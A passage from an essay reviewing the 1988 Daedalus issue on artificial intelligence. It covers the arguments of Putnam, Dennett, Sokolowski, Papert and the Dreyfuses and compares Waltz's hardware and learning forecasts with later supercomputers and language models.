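| Ukuk's neighbour | no | yes | yes |
| Ukuk | yes | yes | to predict |

Under the weighting rule from the census project, entering the hall perfectly predicts "no" and having spoken Inuit before perfectly predicts "yes", so each has a weight of 1. Ukuk is therefore equally far from both stored people, and the distances don't favour the sensible answer. More records of the same two kinds would not change the distances, because the weights depend on proportions, not totals.

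A programmer could fix this by recording whether each person spoke a given language, whichever it was, before and after. A French speaker who entered the hall and still spoke French would then match Ukuk exactly, and the program would get the answer right. But the programmer has to see that French and Inuit are the same kind of thing for this purpose, which raises the Dreyfuses' question again.

If the solution is to give machines more background knowledge, Putnam sees two ways to do it. Researchers could write it all down, which would take generations and might be impossible. The result would probably be a giant, unimaginative expert system, unable to detect when its background knowledge was wrong. Or they could build a machine that learns from people, as a child does while learning a language. He says only the second project deserves the name "artificial intelligence". It is also very hard,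 because much of what people know is implicit in what they say, and a machine has to understand their language to extract it.

Waltz chose learning because writing everything down is too big a job for programmers, which is much the same reason Putnam rejects that approach. But Waltz did not expect machines to learn quite as children do. In his 1987 paper, he noted that computers can remember whole dictionaries and large text files word for word but lack people's perception and reasoning. He thought infant-like learning might therefore be unsuitable for computer language systems, even if someone built a brainlike machine.

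Putnam also considers the linguist Noam Chomsky's view that much of language is innate. A young bird may need to hear adults before it can produce its species' call, but it is born ready to learn it. If human language is like this, programmers would have to reproduce a vast inborn system. Waltz saw the same obstacle, but he was more optimistic because he hoped engineers could overcome it, though he had no worked-out method for doing so.

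Putnam allowed that there might be one way of learning that works for any topic, as the optimists believed, but he thought nobody had an interesting idea of how it would work. He suggested that *Daedalus* wait for one before publishing an issue on AI. Memory-based reasoning was at least a candidate, since the same calculation works on both symptoms and job titles. But people still had to choose what went into the records, so it was only part of what Putnam wanted.

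### Dennett's reply

In *When Philosophers Encounter Artificial Intelligence*, Dennett accuses Putnam of leaving out the most likely possibility, that the mind is like a gadget, with some elegant parts and some makeshift fixes. Biologists find this mixture throughout nature. The mind might instead be like a crystal, governed by a few deep laws, or it might be chaos. Dennett says Putnam treats the worst case, an astronomical number of unrelated tricks, as the only alternative to a Master Program. Waltz's position fits the gadget view well, since he borrowed Minsky's society of mind.

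Douglas Lenat's CYC project was already attempting Putnam's first option, writing everything down. His group was trying to enter by hand all the facts that an encyclopedia states or takes for granted, such as that people prefer not to have their feet cut off. Estimates put the work at centuries of one person's time. Dennett reports that most leading people in AI shared Putnam's doubts about CYC, but he disagrees with Putnam about how to settle the matter. He argues that proofs that something is impossible often rest on hidden assumptions, like the notorious proofs that bumblebees can't fly. Dennett says philosophers respond with more argument, while AI researchers say "Build it and see".

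Dennett admitted that AI had solved none of the ancient riddles about the mind. He thought its best contribution to philosophy was a new problem, the frame problem. Plato compared a person's knowledge to birds in an aviary, whose owner possesses them all but still has to catch the one he wants. A robot approaching a cliff must likewise recall the right facts about falling in time to stop. Waltz used "frame problem" more narrowly, for the difficulty of writing rules about which facts stay true after an event. His parallel memory helps with Dennett's version because the computer compares every stored case at once, but it finds the right one only if its measure of similarity is right.

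Putnam answered in two endnotes. In note 8 he denies ever claiming to have proved AI impossible, and complains that Dennett is repeating AI researchers' insults about armchair philosophers. In note 10 he says that evolution may have changed the mind an astronomical number of times and still left it well organised, with general principles that explain how its parts work together. In his view, if the mind looks chaotic when modelled as a computer, that shows only that a computer is a poor model of the brain.

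Putnam is right that his essay contains no proof of impossibility. He writes that researchers "may never get very far", which allows that the optimists could be right. But note 10 weakens his original argument. He had based his pessimism on the number of evolution's tricks, which matters less if general principles organise them. In that case he needs a reason to think that a computer could not capture those principles, and in the note he raises that possibility without arguing for it.

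### Real and apparent intelligence

Sokolowski begins *Natural and Artificial Intelligence* by distinguishing two senses of the word "artificial". Artificial flowers only look like flowers, but artificial light really is light. Critics of AI use the word in the first sense and supporters in the second. Sokolowski tries to clarify what would have to be true for the supporters to be right.

Turing's test credits a machine with intelligence if it behaves intelligently. Sokolowski finds this insufficient because a person who sees only the machine's typed answers has a limited view, just as someone may see artificial flowers only from angles where they look real. He points out that a calculator does remarkable things, but only someone who is deceived would say that it thinks. Waltz had used calculators to illustrate how machines might outdo people. The two points are compatible, because a machine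 can outperform people at a task without understanding it.

Sokolowski doesn't treat machine thinking as absurd. He compares it to writing, which already lets a thought have effects when the thinker is absent, as a neon hotel sign does. Early writing recorded things like the royal treasury, and nobody then could have imagined Shakespeare. Expert systems may be a similarly modest start. But they mostly draw conclusions from premises that people supply, and Sokolowski names three other parts of thinking that a machine may or may not be capable of.

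He calls one of them quotation, meaning the ability to appreciate and state how things seem to someone else. Ordinary logic works from a single point of view, and the AI researcher Raymond Reiter acknowledged that the nonmonotonic logics of the time did too. Waltz's comparison of conversation to charades depends on this ability, since a good player thinks about how the other person will interpret a clue. Waltz did not explain how a machine would do that.

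A program can choose between categories that people have given it, but Sokolowski asks whether a new distinction can "dawn" on a machine, the way a person may suddenly see that a difficult situation is both threatening and tempting. Waltz's account of an infant's mind includes something like this, because new agents form to record the similarities and differences between events. His working systems did less, since the census program found a difference between "attorney" and "attorneys", but people had supplied both the words and the industry categories.

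The third is desire. Some philosophers hold that desires set our goals and reason only finds the means, and a computer might do well at such reasoning. Sokolowski replies that thought also changes what people want. They want dinner and not just nourishment, and can want justice or forgiveness, which only a thinking being could want. He asks whether a machine could have such desires, or even curiosity, or whether "all the wanting" will always be ours.

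Waltz similarly asked what kind of body a machine would need in order to understand and not "merely simulate understanding", but he didn't answer the question. Desire raises a problem within his essay, because he wanted machines to find their own goals but expected them to lack ordinary motivation. The substitutes he suggested, which included something like pleasure at reaching a goal, would help a machine decide when to stop but wouldn't give it a reason to start.

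## Papert's objection about scale, and how the exchange was later judged

In *One AI or Many?*, Papert argues that symbolic AI researchers and connectionists were making the same mistake of looking for one mechanism that would explain all intelligence. He compares this to studying how life began in order to learn how a tiger looks. Neuron-like units might be involved in both playing chess and falling in love without explaining how the two differ. Unlike the philosophers in the issue, Papert had spent years proving theorems about neural networks, and he worried mainly about what would happen when the networks grew.

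### The Snow White story

Papert tells the usual history of connectionism as a version of Snow White. Cybernetics had two daughters, one who built models of the mind from simplified neurons and one who built them from computer programs. They got on well until the early 1960s, when "Lord DARPA" arrived with more research money than anyone had seen. The second sister wanted all of it, so two huntsmen, Minsky and Papert, set out to kill her rival with a book, *Perceptrons*. But they brought back a pig's heart, and Snow White lived on in a few laboratories until the 1980s.

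The pig's heart stands for how little the book had proved. The book showed serious limits in one-layer perceptrons, and Papert concedes that it was misleading to suggest that such perceptrons were the heart of connectionism. He also admits to some hostility, because he and Minsky thought researchers were wasting money and effort on practical applications. But he says they mostly wanted to find out what such networks are good for, and that more than half the book is about things perceptrons can do. For example, a small one-layer perceptron can easily tell triangles from squares, but only a very large one can learn to tell whether a figure is a single connected object.

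The Dreyfuses are less forgiving, pointing out that Minsky and Papert ran a laboratory that competed with the perceptron projects for support, and that the two began circulating drafts of their attack around 1965. In the mathematical part of the book, Minsky and Papert ignored Rosenblatt's work on multilayer machines, yet they offered an "intuitive judgment" that adding layers would be "sterile". The Dreyfuses think other AI researchers accepted this judgment because they shared a prejudice against holism, the view that a network's knowledge may be spread across the whole and need not divide into parts a person could name.

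They also say that prejudice alone is "too simple" an explanation. In the 1960s, perceptron researchers needed a huge amount of calculation just to tell horizontal lines from vertical ones, while symbolic programs seemed to prove theorems with little effort. Most people in the field assumed theorem-proving was the more important part of intelligence, so the symbolic programs appeared to be much further ahead.

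That second reason explains more than Papert's. He blames AI researchers' desire for universal mechanisms, which led people to treat a result about some networks as if it applied to all of them. This may explain why they read too much into the book, but not why only network research collapsed. In 1972 James Lighthill reviewed the symbolic programs and found that they also broke down as problems grew, yet symbolic AI continued to dominate the field. Mikel Olazaran put more weight on institutions in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996). He argued that the case against networks became the official view as symbolic AI researchers gained control of funding and authority, and that researchers rewrote the history when networks revived.

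### Why 2,232 training cycles worried Papert

Papert's example is a small network from *Parallel Distributed Processing*, which he calls Exor. It had to learn whether two inputs, *x* and *y*, each either 1 or 0, are different. A one-layer network can't do this. Suppose its single output unit switches on when

*ax* + *by* ≥ *t*.

The unit must stay off when both inputs are 0, so *t* must be greater than 0. It must switch on when only one input is 1, so *a* and *b* must each be at least *t*. But then if both inputs are 1, the total is at least 2*t*, and the unit switches on when it should stay off.

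One hidden unit is enough to solve the problem. If *h* is 1 only when both inputs are 1, the output unit can switch on when

*x* + *y* − 2*h* − 1 ≥ 0.

A programmer could write this immediately, but Exor had to find suitable weights by trial and correction. It needed 2,232 training cycles, an average of 558 for each of the four possible pairs of inputs.

Papert accepted that an optimist could be impressed that Exor learned at all, but he wanted to know why it learned so slowly. In effect, it was using the same connections to learn both to answer yes to one-zero and to answer yes to zero-one. Either is much easier to learn alone. He and Minsky had proved that, for perceptrons, combining tasks in this way can multiply the difficulty by an arbitrarily large factor.

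Connectionists liked that a network does many things at once and spreads each piece of knowledge across all its connections. Papert thought these two qualities were in tension, and noted that people separate their activities into rooms and offices for good reason. He granted that nobody could dismiss the idea on intuition, since every part of a hologram stores a whole picture, but he wanted a mathematical analysis of when it works and what trade-offs it involves. In a new chapter for a reissue of *Perceptrons*, he and Minsky suggested that connectionist theory might be "built on quicksand", because every demonstration was tiny and nobody had shown that larger networks would perform as well. He expected networks to "scale very badly", like programs that search by brute force.

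This was a reason for caution, but not a proof. The theorem was about perceptrons, which differ from networks with hidden units, and Exor was a single small experiment.

Waltz had rejected heuristic search because it would not scale up, so he had to take the same complaint about networks seriously. He wrote that networks generally needed tens of thousands of trials to learn "moderately complex" behaviour. His memory-based reasoning avoids the particular problem Papert raised, because each case has its own record and a new one doesn't overwrite the others. But it has to store and compare all the records, which is why he needed a parallel computer.

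The two men agreed that no single learning mechanism would produce a whole mind. Waltz expected learning to produce separate modules, and Papert wanted AI to study how kinds of knowledge differ. They disagreed about the role of supercomputers. Waltz based his whole timetable on them. Papert called them a "sustaining myth" of connectionism, since connectionist demonstrations could have run in 1970.

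### Whether the hardware arrived on time

Waltz gave the brain's processing rate in bits per second, but supercomputer rankings use arithmetic operations per second. His figures imply 7.2 × 10¹⁹ bits per second for the brain. He took his estimate from Schwartz, who had put the rate at up to 10¹⁸ operations per second, so one operation corresponds to about 72 bits. On that conversion, Waltz predicted that $20 million would buy 10¹⁸ operations per second by 2012.

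The TOP500 list has ranked the world's fastest supercomputers since 1993. The table compares Waltz's schedule for a $20 million machine with the top-ranked machines on that list, regardless of their cost.

| Year | Waltz's schedule (operations per second) | Fastest on the TOP500 (operations per second) |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 2.5 × 10¹⁴ | 1.3 × 10¹² |
| 2008 | 2.5 × 10¹⁷ | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ |
| 2012 | 10¹⁸ | 1.8 × 10¹⁶ |
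| 2022 | already reached | 1.1 × 10¹⁸ |

Titan, the fastest supercomputer in 2012, cost about $97 million and was still more than 50 times too slow to meet the target. Frontier passed the target in 2022, but it cost roughly $600 million. Schwartz's forecast was much more accurate. He had doubted that supercomputers would exceed 10¹² operations per second within a decade, and in 1998 the fastest reached 1.3 × 10¹².

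Part of Waltz's error comes from the 72-bit conversion. The first TOP500 leader, in 1993, was a Connection Machine that performed about 6 × 10¹⁰ operations per second. By that conversion, Waltz's five machines of 1988 would already have been four times faster. The 1988 machines were quick at simple work on single bits, while the TOP500 tests multiplication and addition of long numbers. His assumed rate of growth was more realistic, as the fastest machine improved about 850-fold between 1998 and 2008.

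Schwartz was thinking of simple operations on single bytes. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip released in 2022, performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ eight-bit operations per second, so 500 of them would reach the target, at a cost of about $15 million (around $30,000 each). By that measure, Waltz's date was about ten years too early. But Schwartz's estimate was uncertain by a factor of about 100. If the brain needs only 10¹⁶ operations per second, Titan was fast enough in 2012, though it cost nearly five times Waltz's price.

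Waltz's memory forecast was closer. It required the price of 40 million gigabytes, his estimate of the brain's memory, to fall to $20 million by 2017, or 50 cents a gigabyte. Ordinary computer memory still cost roughly $5 to $10 a gigabyte that year, 10 to 20 times his figure. But he had also expected disks to become affordable well before 2017, and they fell below 50 cents a gigabyte in the mid-2000s. By 2017, enough disks to store 40 million gigabytes cost little more than $1 million.

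In his 1998 presidential address, Waltz still expected affordable computing power to match human abilities within 20 years, "at least in principle". He also gave an example that counts against Papert's idea of a myth. He said that practical speech recognition had become possible with few new ideas since the 1970s, and that the main thing missing had been computing power.

### What larger networks could do

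NETtalk, the network that learned to read aloud, had 18,320 connections between its layers (203 × 80 + 80 × 26). In *Getting AI Right* (2022), James Manyika, a technology executive and AI researcher, describes language models with hundreds of billions of adjustable numbers, roughly ten million times as many. Researchers train these models on vast amounts of text, and the models can then write prose or software without separate training for each task. He attributes the success of machine learning partly to the data that came with the internet and partly to chips suited to parallel computation.

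The models have improved quickly since then. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The figure was about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that public models reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. Most of METR's tasks involve software.

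Papert was therefore wrong to expect that networks would scale badly. He was right that the demonstrations of 1988 didn't need supercomputers, but their successors did. Researchers settled the matter by building larger networks, without first producing the analysis he had asked for. They still dispute how much further scaling can go. Manyika (2026), in *Introductory Notes*, reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic considers the power of scaling an empirical fact, while Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, thinks its returns are diminishing.

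The Dreyfuses said that nobody would capture common sense in rules, and the systems that now come closest to having it did not get it from rules. They also suspected that, to generalise as people do, a network would need a humanlike body and human needs. *What Computers Still Can't Do* (Dreyfus, 1992) discusses an example from Lenat, the founder of CYC: "Mary saw a dog in the window. She wanted it." Hubert Dreyfus thought readers know that "it" means the dog by imagining how they would feel, not by relying on facts about dogs and windows.

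He also considers Madeleine, a woman described by the neurologist Oliver Sacks. She was blind from birth and could not use her hands to read braille, but had learned common sense from books that others read to her. Opponents used her case to argue that intelligence doesn't need a body. Dreyfus replied that she had a body, feelings and social skills, and that these may have allowed her to learn from the books.

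Language models have no such body, yet they routinely interpret sentences like the one about Mary. A defender of Dreyfus could reply that the models get a human sense of what matters from training text written by people with bodies. That may well be true, but it would mean only that bodies were needed to produce the text, not that every system that learns from it must have one. The Dreyfuses' warning about generalisation has held up better. In 2022 Manyika still listed common sense and cases unlike the training data among the hard problems.

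Waltz had expected a truly intelligent machine to need senses, built-in structure and many modules, and ten years later he was surer of this. In the address, he gave the sentence "My dachshund bit our postman on the ear", which is odd only to someone who can picture how high a dachshund reaches. He thought statistical learning from text would not be enough unless researchers also solved perception. He had also come to suspect that "large amounts of handcoding" would be essential. One of his examples was INQUIZIT, a language program with 350,000 word senses that two people had written over 14 years.

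This reversed his 1988 argument that hand coding would be too slow and that machines would have to learn much of their structure. His 1988 forecast was better, because language models learn from text and nobody writes out their word senses. The computer scientist Richard Sutton draws a general rule from such cases, which Manyika summarises as saying that building human knowledge into AI helps in the short term but holds back progress later. Waltz may still be right about machines that have to act in the physical world. Fei-Fei Li, a leading researcher in computer vision, argues that AI needs a body and models of three-dimensional space.

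The game of Go also supports Waltz. In 1998 he said that human champions faced no threat from AI "anytime soon", because the game depends on recognising patterns. In 2016 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat a leading champion by combining neural networks, which suggested promising moves and judged positions, with a tree search that explored what would follow. This design is close to the hybrid of memory and symbolic checking that Waltz had recommended in 1988.

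### How later writers treated the essays

Little commentary on Waltz's essay has been published. Cowan and Sharp cite it twice in the same issue of *Daedalus*, and the MIT Press volume *The Artificial Intelligence Debate* reprinted it with the issue's other essays. Margaret Boden's anthology *The Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence* (1990) included the Dreyfuses' essay but not Waltz's.

By 1992 Hubert Dreyfus thought he had won the argument about symbolic AI. He presented his book as a view of "a bygone period of history" and said that the arrival of the connectionists had completed the decline of the symbolic programme. He was less sure about the connectionists and asked, much as Papert had, whether they were relying on isolated successes that might not generalise, as AI researchers had in the 1960s.

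Dreyfus also says he dropped an idea that resembles Waltz's. He and Stuart had once suggested that the brain might store whole situations, like holograms, along with the responses that had worked in them. A person would then react to a new situation by matching it to an old one. He came to find this "somewhat vague and implausible", and preferred neural networks because they don't need to store cases. If he was right, memory-based reasoning is a poor model of the mind, although it could still be useful for sorting census returns.

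*Daedalus* did not devote another issue to AI until 2022. In his introduction to that issue, Manyika quotes Putnam's advice that the journal wait for an interesting idea about general learning. Manyika treats the wait as over, replying that much had happened since, mostly because of the success of machine learning. Putnam might not have been fully satisfied, because he had asked for an idea about how such learning works, and a machine can learn many subjects before anyone understands how.

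The journal returned to the subject in 2026 with an issue on the uses of AI in science. Manyika, who edited that issue too, recalls the 1988 issue as mixing disappointment with a sense that the field was about to be reborn. He cites Putnam as an example of the first and the Dreyfuses as an example of the second.
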